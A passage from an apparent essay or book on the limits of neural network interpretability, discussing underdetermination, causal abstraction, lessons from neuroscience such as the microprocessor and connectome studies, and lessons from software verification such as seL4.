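Theorists could make the result more general by identifying a property that training reliably produces and proving that it makes circuits easy to find. The most informative refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture would be a family of networks that behave in an extremely unlikely way but have no short hint that any fast checker could use. ARC warns that the conjecture's exact wording might fail for an uninteresting technical reason, so a refutation would count against explanation only if attempts to repair the conjecture failed. It would be much stronger evidence if ordinary training produced such networks.

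## If many explanations fit one network, is any of them right?

Suppose a team finds a circuit that is small enough to follow and that matches a model on every input the team tries. A second team may find a different circuit that matches just as well, or interpret the first circuit differently. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the criteria for a good explanation single it out. The argument from underdetermination holds that explanations of neural networks are not identifiable, and draws a strong conclusion:

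1. For any trained network, several incompatible explanations pass every test.
2. If nothing favours one explanation over its rivals, none of them describes what the network really does.
3. So no explanation describes what a network really does.

Whether the first premise is true depends on which tests researchers use.

### Eight readings of a small network

We can count some explanations of the textbook's exclusive-or network, treating any output above zero as a 1. On the four inputs, the first hidden unit takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and the second takes 0 and 1. To read the units as logic gates, we decide which values of each unit mean yes and which mean no. We can work out the right answer for all four inputs from these readings as long as 0 and 1 have opposite meanings in each unit. The first unit's value of 2 can mean either yes or no, so that unit has four possible readings. The second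 has two ("both inputs are on" and its opposite), so eight explanations match the network's output on every input.

One experiment eliminates half of the explanations. We run the network on the inputs 0 and 1, but set the first unit to 2, the value it normally takes when both inputs are on. The second unit stays at 0, so the output is 2, which counts as a 1.

| Reading of the first unit | Predicted output | Actual output |
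|---|---|---|
| At least one input is on | 1 | 1 |
| No input is on | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one input is on | 0 | 1 |
| Either no input or both are on | 0 | 1 |

The four remaining explanations pass every other swap of this kind. They differ only in which value of each unit means "yes", so they are one explanation with its labels switched.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched for explanations much more thoroughly, using networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough to list every candidate explanation. One strategy was to find a circuit that reproduced the network's behaviour and then interpret it. The other was to start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the activations. Neither strategy singled out one explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network. In *Tracking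 Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) describe this as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits.

Because the search was exhaustive, a poor search method can't explain the result. But a logical function of a few inputs allows very few tests, so we should expect many explanations to pass them all. A language model allows vastly more tests, though the number of candidate explanations is also vastly larger.

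### A rock that runs every program

Putnam gave an extreme version of this argument in 1988. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains it and replies to it. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because outside radiation and gravity keep changing it slightly. Now consider a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B. If we label all the rock's states in odd minutes "A" and all its states in even minutes "B", then over seven minutes the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine does. We can choose labels this way for any machine that takes no input, so the rock seems to implement all of them.

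Searle (1990) similarly claimed in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall had the same structure as the program.

Chalmers replies that a program also determines what would happen in states that did not occur and for inputs that nobody gave. The labels for the rock cover only one seven-minute history. If conditions had been slightly different, the rock might have entered a state with no label, or gone from a state labeled A to the wrong next state.

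Chalmers himself points out that this requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose one machine outputs zero whatever happens, and another checks whether each input is prime and then outputs zero either way. We then add to the first machine a recorder that lists all its inputs and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. The first machine is now in a different physical state for every possible series of inputs, so we can label each state with whatever the prime-checking machine would be doing after the same inputs. The labels hold even for inputs that never occurred, but the first machine still doesn't check for primes.

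Chalmers therefore adds that the states of a program have parts, and that each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The regions must also affect one another as the program specifies. Very few objects have the right structure for a complex program. But the philosopher Shagrir notes that, on Chalmers's account, one system can still implement several automata at once.

Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection was that something is a computation only relative to someone who interprets it as one. People still defend similar views. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) takes up the mistake of treating an abstract computational description as a physical process, which Lerchner calls the "abstraction fallacy". It distinguishes this from using such descriptions because they are useful, and most interpretability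 research needs only useful descriptions. Engineers can rely on an explanation that correctly predicts what will happen when they change a network, whether or not computation depends on an observer.

### Causal abstraction

Interpretability researchers have a precise version of Chalmers's requirement, called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a way of translating the network's activations into the algorithm's variables such that, for every permitted change,

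translation of (changed network's run) = run of (algorithm with the matching change)

This resembles Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition for coarse-graining a cellular automaton, but it covers experimental changes as well as ordinary runs. Researchers usually swap activations between two inputs, as in the exclusive-or network, and measure how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

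*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The child or chimpanzee sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs match or both are mismatched. Two circles are like two squares, because both pairs match, but two circles are not like a square and a triangle. An obvious algorithm is to check whether each pair matches, then compare the answers. In earlier work, researchers found that a network trained on the puzzle implemented this algorithm, but they could not find separate groups of units for the two intermediate answers. They found the answers only after rotating the activation space, which amounts to using directions instead of units.

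A rotation is one kind of alignment map, a reversible way of rewriting a layer's activations before translating them. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the map can be.

### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

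- The possible inputs could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

These are fairly mild. For example, the second almost certainly holds for a language model with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding.

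Roughly, the theorem works because every input leaves distinct activations, so an alignment map can identify the input from them and give the algorithm's variables the values they should have. After a swap, the map can convert the new values back into activations that produce the right output, because the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The second assumption gives every layer something like the recorder that Chalmers added to his machine. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as a stronger version of the old arguments about rocks and walls.

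Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can often find such maps in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they tested checks the order of the names, then picks the one that fits. They looked for it in language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million weights, using small neural networks as alignment maps. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly when their weights were still random.

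A model with random weights can't complete these sentences, so the maps must have learned to do the task themselves. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post, makes the same argument about the rock. If we match each step of a program to a whole number, the list 1, 2, 3 and so on "implements" the program too, but only because the matching itself writes out the program's steps.

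The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it. In the puzzle about pairs, Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Their maps for this algorithm got only about half the swaps right, apparently because the maps were not powerful enough.

### Three ways to limit the map

Researchers can allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model, complicated maps succeeded throughout training, but the success of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task. We would expect this if linear maps captured something the model had learned. Another reason to favour linear maps is that each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums, so later layers can easily use information stored linearly.

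But linear maps sometimes did better on the swaps than the model did on the task, so they too may add something that isn't in the model. Some networks also store information non-linearly. Researchers trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks stored each symbol's position in the size of its activations. Geiger and colleagues know of no large language model that stores a variable of an algorithm non-linearly, but researchers who look only for linear storage would miss such a case.

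Researchers can also add the length of the alignment map to the length of the explanation and prefer the shortest total. A rotation of a layer with 16 units takes 120 numbers to specify, however many inputs it covers. A map that treats every input as a special case needs at least one entry per input, so it becomes far longer than the rotation as the number of inputs grows. Dennett's test for real patterns rules out this kind of cheating in much the same way.

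Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map. Researchers who study probes had the same dispute. Some proposed measuring complexity and errors together in bits, but this did not settle it. A short explanation could also be wrong, since training might produce a clumsy algorithm. Geiger and colleagues reply that neural networks seem to learn in ways that favour compression, so they may often learn simple algorithms.

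The best remedy is to test explanations on new inputs. A map that Sutter and colleagues tested mostly failed on sentences with names that were not in its training data. A correct explanation should work on inputs beyond those used to find it. Suppose a child solves the puzzle about pairs by making two comparisons and then comparing the answers. If the child can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should also be able to solve the puzzle with arrows. Geiger and colleagues report some success of this kind with language models, where variables that researchers had located with linear maps helped predict how well the models would do on altered versions of a task.

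### Same algorithm, different networks

Even if nobody can single out one explanation, it may be possible to tell whether two networks work the same way. Sun and Toneva call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They compare whole families of networks because Méloux and colleagues showed that a single circuit can have many interpretations.

Their test doesn't require a description of either algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering only components that play no part in the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or those of the other model, measuring similarity by how well a linear map converts one set into the other. The score is 0 if the variant is always closer and 1 if it is closer only half the time, which means this measure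 can't distinguish the two models.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed four algorithms that sort the list and two that count the numbers, and made 100 networks for each. Each of the 600 networks was right at least 96% of the time. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

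They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Other researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights was equivalent to one with 160 million, which suggests that researchers could apply what they learn from the smaller model to the larger one. But two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, for unknown reasons.

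These results are evidence that some algorithms describe a network better than others. The sorting and counting networks behaved almost identically, yet a test that used no information about sorting or counting could distinguish them. But the test depends on a linear measure of similarity and on knowing which components are irrelevant to the task. Sun and Toneva also accept that the differences disappear if researchers allow every possible alignment map.

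### One true account

The second premise, that none of several equally good explanations can be right, is weaker than the first, because equally good explanations may all be true. In the exclusive-or network, "the first unit detects whether any input is on" and "the first unit counts the inputs" are both correct for the four original inputs, and the second explanation only adds detail.

Williams and colleagues criticise interpretability researchers for assuming that every network has "One True Decomposition" into parts. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, may give a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on the researcher's settings. This looks like a failure only if one set of features has to be the right one. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding, and they expect different purposes to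 need different decompositions.

Accepting several explanations of one network doesn't mean accepting all of them, because some conflict. Suppose someone says the exclusive-or network outputs 1 when exactly one input is on, where any positive number counts as on. This predicts an output of 1 for the inputs 2 and 0. The explanation that the network adds its inputs predicts 0, which is correct. When two explanations disagree about some input or some change to the network, an experiment can show that at least one of them is wrong. If they agree about every input and every change, choosing between them makes no difference to what anyone could predict or control.

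Having several explanations that fit one network therefore rules out claiming that only one is true more often than it rules out understanding the network. It is still a practical risk, because two explanations might disagree only about a rare, dangerous case, and researchers who had found only one wouldn't know there was a disagreement to investigate.

Researchers could find out how common such conflicts are by giving several teams the same trained networks and asking each team to explain one behaviour. The teams would have to state their explanations in advance, use maps of limited complexity, and show that their methods fail on networks with random weights. A program would then search for inputs and swaps on which the explanations disagree, and researchers would run the network on them to see which predictions were correct. If most of the surviving explanations agreed on these new cases,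 or differed only in detail, having many explanations would be harmless. If they kept contradicting one another as the tests became stricter, passing today's tests would be poor evidence that an explanation is right. If some of the networks had algorithms written by hand, like those of Sun and Toneva, researchers could also check whether the surviving explanations tend to be true.

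## What does the study of brains show?

Neuroscientists have spent more than a century trying to work out how networks of cells produce behaviour, and they are still far from explaining a human brain. A sceptic can argue that artificial networks will resist explanation in the same way, but Potts concluded from biology that they should be easier to explain. Who is right depends on why brains are hard to explain. It could be because what brains do is complex, which may also be true of large artificial networks, or because living cells are hard to measure, which is not a problem for artificial networks.

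### Too simple to understand ourselves

According to a popular saying, if our brains were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand them. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced it to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who attributed it to his father, Emerson Pugh, and dated it to about 1938. Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* identifies the father as a physicist and notes that people often attribute a version of the saying to the biologist Lyall Watson.

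The saying assumes that a mind can understand only things simpler than itself. But a system can contain a complete description of itself, as some computer programs do when they print their own code. One brain also doesn't have to hold the whole explanation if specialists can divide it among themselves.

Even if the saying were true of brains, it wouldn't apply to current AI. A human brain has something like 100 trillion connections, about a hundred times the number of weights in a trillion-weight model.

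The philosopher Colin McGinn made a more careful argument in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never let it grasp it. Monkeys, for instance, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn thinks people are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. Introspection, he argues, shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. If we study the brain instead, our senses present only things laid out in space, and we only ever need more physical properties to explain what we observe.

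McGinn's argument is about consciousness. He accepts that everything physical has a purely physical explanation, and regards the mind-body problem as a different level of mystery from the causes of behaviour. Explaining how a network counts letters means explaining some numbers in terms of other numbers, which his argument does not rule out.

People could still be unable to grasp an "alien concept" of the kind that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe. A sceptic would need to establish this by identifying a limit in how people form concepts, as McGinn tried to do. McGinn calls the long failure to explain consciousness only "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

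In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) object that McGinn conflates two kinds of understanding. We might be unable to grasp a theory intuitively and still be able to find it, state it and know that it is true. For example, physicists calculate very successfully with quantum mechanics, though many say it makes no intuitive sense. Researchers might develop a theory of a language model that is equally unintuitive and useful.

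### Six questions about a circuit

A theorem about brains does concern behaviour. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, imagines an ideal laboratory that studies one animal doing one task. The experimenters have a complete wiring map, and can stimulate or silence any set of neurons while recording all of them. If they comprehensively understood how the animal does the task, Ramaswamy argues, they could quickly answer basic questions like these:

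1. Which k neurons can produce the behaviour when all the others are silent?
2. Which k neurons can do so with none to spare?
3. What is the smallest set of neurons that can do so?
4. Which single neurons can the behaviour never do without?
5. How many sets of k neurons are there whose silencing always stops the behaviour, with none to spare?
6. Which k neurons form such a set?

Experimenters already have partial answers for real animals, some of them surprising. Ramaswamy cites a movement task that animals can do without the motor cortex, and an object-detection task that they can do with their whiskers but without the part of the cortex devoted to whiskers.

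Ramaswamy proves that the questions are hard by converting an NP-complete puzzle into the neural circuit of a hypothetical animal. The puzzle is to decide, from a list of who knows whom, whether there are k people who all know one another. The circuit has one middle neuron for each person, and two middle neurons are connected if the people they represent know each other. A sensory neuron makes every middle neuron fire once. A middle neuron then fires a second time only if at least k − 1 of the neurons connected to it have just fired together. The motor neuron, which produces the behaviour, fires if all the middle neurons fire at once, or if k of them fire twice in a row.

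Suppose an experimenter silences all but k of the middle neurons. The behaviour continues only if those k neurons are all connected to one another, which means that the k people all know one another. A method that could always quickly find a working set of a given size would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

Ramaswamy concludes that all six questions require exponentially many experiments in the worst case, unless P = NP. This is slightly too strong. P ≠ NP rules out methods whose work grows polynomially, but showing that the work must grow exponentially requires a further assumption. The proof also applies to the total work of planning and running the experiments, not to the number of experiments alone.

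A question can have a huge number of possible answers and still be easy. A road network can have an enormous number of routes between two towns, but, as Ramaswamy points out, an electronic map easily finds the shortest one. The 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* form about 9 × 10³⁰ sets of 20, but that number alone doesn't make the questions hard.

Neuroscientists are also short of time, because most of the animals they care about have more neurons than seconds of life. A person has about 86 billion neurons and lives for about 2.5 billion seconds, so an experimenter who silenced one neuron per second from birth would never finish. The worm is an exception, and silencing every pair of its neurons, at one pair per second, would take about 13 hours. But silencing every set of three at the same rate would take more than seven weeks, and the worm lives for only two or three weeks.

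Engineers don't have this problem with an artificial network, because they can copy it and run the copies side by side. At a thousand runs a second, they could silence every pair among 10,000 units in 14 hours. The worst-case result still applies to artificial networks, since it holds even for an exact simulation that experimenters can manipulate at will.

But like the other hardness theorems, Ramaswamy's is about circuits built to encode a puzzle. He finds it worrying that these circuits look simple, and expects circuits that do more complex things to be at least as hard. That doesn't follow, because a circuit can do something complex in an orderly way. Quasi-minimal circuits also remain easy to find. Ramaswamy estimates that finding one in a brain with a hundred billion neurons would take about 40 experiments.

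### The Donkey Kong transistor

It is hard to tell whether the methods of neuroscience work, because nobody knows the correct explanation of a brain to check their results against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tested these methods on the 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early Apple and Atari machines and that engineers understand completely. (Kording later co-wrote the argument that skilled networks may have no compact description.) Other researchers had dissolved the 6502's casing, photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors well enough to simulate all of it.

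The chip's "behaviours" were three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Any student of computer engineering can explain what the chip does while running them. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, moves numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic, then fetches the next instruction. Jonas and Kording asked whether standard methods for analysing brain data, applied to the chip, would recover anything like this account.

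| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,560 stop every game, and 186 stop just one | What job any of them does |
| Matching activity to the brightness of the last pixel | A few transistors with strong preferences | None of the five examples relates directly to brightness |
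| Comparing transistors' activity | Weak links between pairs, strong ones across groups | The simple interactions behind this pattern |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing which region's past helps predict another's future | Some real influences, such as decoder on status bits | Other real influences, such as accumulator on registers |
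| Summarising all activity with six signals | The clock, and the switch between reading and writing | How the chip processes information |

The transistors that stopped only one game when disabled carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that happened to matter when that game started up. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might have concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

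People do understand the processor, so this doesn't show that it can't be understood. Jonas and Kording write that neuroscientists would fail to understand the chip "given the approaches they are currently taking", and Jonas, in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, describes the aim as exposing the shortcomings of those techniques. The test was rather harsh on the techniques, because the simulated chip only started the games and never played them, and Jonas and Kording didn't write programs that would make it repeat a single operation. They think that such programs would have made the results much more meaningful, and that anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

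The study weakens the argument from past failure. If respectable methods with perfect data can fail on a fully understandable system, then similar failures on language models are weak evidence that those models can't be understood. The study also refutes the idea that full access is enough, since Jonas and Kording could see and change every transistor and their methods still failed.

A chip may be easier to understand than a brain or a trained network because its designers built it from modules, which they built from smaller modules. Nobody designed such a hierarchy into a language model, and Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has one.

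### A worm, a compass and some maps

In 1986, White and colleagues published a map of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which they made by tracing its 302 neurons through thousands of electron microscope images. Biologists have explained several of the worm's reflexes, such as backing away from a touch on the head, partly by killing single neurons and watching what the worm could no longer do. But forty years after the map was published, nobody can fully explain the worm's behaviour.

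One reason is that the map lacks information that every copy of an artificial network contains. It shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly, or whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. In 2023, Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how activity spread through its head. The results often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't connected to. The worm's map is therefore like a diagram of a language model that omits the weights and some of the connections.

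Neuroscientists have had much more success with the fruit fly's compass. Theorists proposed in the 1990s that an animal could keep track of its heading with a ring of neurons. Neighbours in the ring would excite one another and inhibit the rest, so that only one patch of the ring could be active at a time. In 2015, Seelig and Jayaraman found such a patch in a ring-shaped part of the fly's brain. It moved around the ring as the fly turned, even in the dark. Kim and colleagues (2017) then used light to switch on neurons elsewhere in the ring. A new patch formed there and the old one disappeared, as the theory predicted. Other neurons, which are active when the fly turns, connect to the ring one step to the side and so move the patch around it.

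This explanation is short, and it predicts the results of experiments. It was easier to find because theorists had said what to look for and the neurons lie in a ring. Researchers who look for circles in a language model's activations get no such hint from its layout. But the mechanism isn't unique to flies. When Cueva and colleagues (2020) trained artificial networks to track a heading from turning speed, the networks developed both a ring and units that shift the activity around it.

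A much larger wiring map followed in 2024, covering the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned this map into a simple simulation. They assumed that every neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, that more contact points make a stronger connection, and that a neuron's likely chemical messenger determines whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. When they activated the simulated sugar sensors, the simulation predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. Experiments on real flies largely confirmed these predictions.

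Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) used a wiring map and a guess about a brain circuit's purpose to predict its activity. They built an artificial network with the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting pathway, which has 64 types of cell, and trained the unknown connection strengths so that the network could detect motion in videos. Although they used no recordings of brain activity, the network's activity matched findings from 26 earlier studies. In Marr's terms, knowing the goal and part of the implementation was enough to predict much of the algorithm.

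The mouse map of 2025 covers only a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, but it includes around 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Researchers had first recorded about 75,000 of these neurons while the mouse watched videos. They found that neurons with similar preferences are more likely to connect, even when they compared only neurons that come close enough to touch. An AI model trained on recordings predicted how neurons would respond to new kinds of video.

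Wiring maps have been useful, particularly for short pathways and when researchers already knew what a circuit was for. They haven't yet produced an explanation of a whole animal. *Neuroscience needs behavior*, which discusses the microprocessor study, questions whether examining the processor is the best way to infer the processes behind behaviour. Work on the fly's compass supports this doubt, because researchers began with a problem that the fly has to solve.

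### Better predictions, worse explanations

The AI model of the mouse's visual cortex is itself a neural network, so researchers are using one poorly understood system to predict another. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that this is part of a lasting trade-off between prediction and understanding.

One of Chirimuuta's examples comes from devices that let people move a cursor or a robotic arm with their brain activity. The earliest method, from 1986, assumes that each neuron in the motor cortex has a preferred direction, and adds these directions together, weighted by how fast each neuron fires. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires three times as fast as one that prefers "left", the arm moves about 18 degrees left of straight down. It is easy to see how a change in firing would change the movement. But the method also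 assumes that the preferred directions are evenly spread, which is false. Later researchers trained a neural network to convert firing into movement without assuming anything about what the neurons represent. The network was faster and more accurate, but nobody could predict, even roughly, how a change in firing would affect the arm.

Models of vision changed in the same way. Early ones added up the light in different parts of a cell's field of view. They predicted the cell's responses to dots and bars but failed for natural scenes, where neural networks predict the responses well.

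Chirimuuta borrows a test from physics, by which someone understands a theory if they can foresee the general character of its results without doing the exact calculation. The old models pass because people can draw them, their assumptions are stated, their outputs change in proportion to their inputs, and their formulas are known. The networks fail because they have none of these properties. Chirimuuta says better tools for interpreting the networks might help but wouldn't remove the trade-off. Even if someone wrote out the function a network had learned, it would have far more terms than the old formulas, and those terms would combine in complicated ways.

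That is a comparative claim, weaker than saying that nobody can understand the networks. A description can be harder to follow than a sum of votes and still be manageable. Chirimuuta considers writing out the whole function, but not a coarser description that keeps only what matters, as the Fourier account of clock arithmetic does. Chirimuuta also accepts that the trade-off isn't universal. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives the example of Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse, which have only four variables but both predict the impulse and help explain it.

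Chirimuuta's most useful point for AI is that a false model can give real understanding. If people understand complicated things by simplifying them, researchers should expect their best explanations of a language model to be wrong in places. They can reason with such an explanation and run the network itself when they need exact predictions. However, this approach doesn't help with the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

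A model that predicts accurately can also be wrong about causes. The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease. An algorithm might use the drug's side effects, such as headaches, to predict how much a patient's symptoms will improve. But the headaches don't cause the improvement, so curing them with a painkiller would make the prediction wrong without changing the improvement.

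### What carries over to artificial networks

AI researchers have full access to an artificial network. Neuroscientists have far less access to a brain, and they can't copy it or record every change in it as it develops. If brains have been hard to explain mainly for these reasons, that difficulty is weak evidence about whether AI can be understood.

Brains also have some advantages for researchers. Evolution produced specialised types of cell, and the fly's brain has more than 8,000 of these types. Researchers can often find the same type in every fly and switch it on or off, so one laboratory can build on another's results. The units in a language model's layer all start out alike, and a unit's position within the layer gives no clue to its function. Jonas and Kording thought that having a single type of transistor should make the chip easier to analyse than a brain. A single type does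 make each part easier to describe, but it also means that researchers can't use a part's type as a clue to its function.

Some warnings from neuroscience apply directly to artificial neural networks. If deleting a part removes a behaviour, the behaviour depends on that part, but the part may not be specialised for it. *Trading places* reports that experiments in AI research can similarly tie a function to the wrong group of units, and that engineers can alter a specific behaviour by changing weights outside the group that seemed responsible. Jonas and Kording's proposal to try every method on systems with known answers before trusting it on unknown ones also applies to neural networks.

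Arguing from brains to AI can easily become circular. Sceptics cite the brain as a reason to think artificial networks are hard to understand, while Jonas and Kording suggest that our trouble with artificial networks may mean the brain is hard to understand too, if it learns in a similar way. Failure in one field is independent evidence of difficulty in the other only if researchers know that both failures have the same cause.

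The worm C. elegans offers the best chance of finding out whether brains are hard to understand mainly because measurements are missing. Suppose neuroscientists measured the strength of all its connections and the effects of its chemical signals, and built a simulation that behaved like a real worm in situations it had never been tested on. They would then have the kind of access to the worm's 302 neurons that AI researchers have to billions of weights. If a readable explanation of the worm's behaviour soon followed, missing measurements would have been the main obstacle, and the difficulty of understanding brains would be much weaker evidence that artificial networks can't be understood. If decades of effort still produced no explanation much shorter than the simulation, that would be evidence against interpretability, because it would mean that even a tiny network can be hard to explain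 when researchers can measure everything about it.

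## What does the study of complex software show?

Unlike brains, which evolved, software is written by people in languages meant for other people to read. A sceptic can argue that if programmers can fail to understand their own programs, nobody has much hope of understanding a network that no one wrote. An optimist can reply that engineers repair and extend huge programs every day.

### Programs that outgrew their makers

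Programmers can create worlds of "virtually unlimited complexity", Weizenbaum (1976) wrote in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in the same book that many large programs had already become incomprehensible to their makers. Teams had built these programs over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time other people relied on the programs. The original programmers may not have fully understood them either. In a passage that the blogger Natalie quotes, Weizenbaum wrote that programming is usually a matter of experiment, so people can program things they don't thoroughly understand.

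*What computers shouldn't do*, a lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, illustrates Weizenbaum's claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone might know how Deep Blue worked without knowing why it made a particular move. But this is a different problem from the one that worried Weizenbaum. A full account of one move would be extremely long because Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Its engineers still knew what each step of the search was for, whereas in the programs Weizenbaum had in mind, nobody could any longer explain the purpose of some of the steps.

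*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the complexity of software into two kinds. Accidental complexity comes from the programmer's tools, for example when they require instructions to be written in terms of bits and registers. High-level programming languages removed much of it, and most observers credited them with making programmers at least five times as productive. Essential complexity comes from the job itself. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) mentions that the payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill. A payroll program has to contain them all, whatever language it is written in. Brooks warned that a description of software that leaves out its complexity often leaves out its essence.

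Trained networks probably have both essential and accidental complexity. Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons are essential. Duplicate components and needlessly overlapping features are accidental, and better methods could remove them from an explanation. Brooks pointed out that eliminating all the accidental work would make programming ten times easier only if that work took up more than nine-tenths of the effort. Similarly, if half the length of an explanation came from the way training happened to arrange a network, perfect tools could at most halve it. Nobody knows how much of the length is accidental in this way.

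### The theory in the programmers' heads

A program's complete text and documentation may not be enough to understand it. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a team that had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. A second team set out to extend it to a slightly larger language. They had the annotated code and extensive written discussion of the design, and were highly motivated. Yet several of their main proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and would have ruined the compiler's simple structure with patches. The original team saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the original team's guidance. After about ten years, their additions had made the original structure useless, though it was still visible.

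Naur concluded that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds. Programmers who have the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world and why it is as it is, and can work out how to change the program to meet a new demand. Naur thought they could never write all of this down, because it depends on recognising similarities that no set of rules captures. He said a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running, and that nobody can recover the theory from documents alone.

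On this view, a trained network is dead from the start, because no team ever had a theory of it. But Naur accepted that newcomers can build a theory to fit an existing program. He thought the work was difficult and frustrating, and he worried that the new theory would differ from the original and conflict with parts of the code. A network has no original theory to recover, so any theory that gave researchers Naur's three abilities would be enough. They could test it by changing the network and checking whether it behaved as they expected.

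### Half a metre of proof

Programmers also avoid needing the whole theory at once by dividing a program into modules and limiting how these can affect one another. Someone who uses a sorting routine, for example, only has to know that it sorts. Thousands of people can therefore work on a program that none of them could describe in full.

The strongest evidence that people can master a real program in detail is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls what all the others on a computer may do. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* describes his team's proof that the kernel's code never does anything its specification doesn't allow. The proof is 200,000 lines long and covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it. The project took about 25 person-years, of which Klein attributes about 12 to verifying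 the kernel itself. The work uncovered 144 defects in the C code that earlier use had not revealed. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a further proof that the machine code correctly implements the C.

At 12 person-years for 7,500 lines, a program of a million lines would take about 1,600 person-years. Klein expected well-structured programs to be easier, because kernels like seL4 are not very modular, but he still judged it infeasible to verify millions of lines this way. He proposed building systems so that most of the code doesn't need to be verified. One example is a device that connects a terminal to either of two secret networks but must never let information pass between the networks. It contains copies of Linux, each with around a million lines of unverified code. The kernel restricts what these copies can reach,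 so security should depend only on the kernel and about 2,000 other lines. Engineers could similarly restrict what a neural network can reach without understanding it, though this doesn't help when the danger lies in the answers they want from it.

### Checking a proof without understanding it

In 1979, De Millo and colleagues predicted that program verification was bound to fail. They wrongly claimed that a verifier would never return the message "VERIFIED" for a real program. In their imagined example, a programmer feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back that message with 20,000 lines of proof. That is about 67 lines of proof per line of code, while seL4 needed only about 27.

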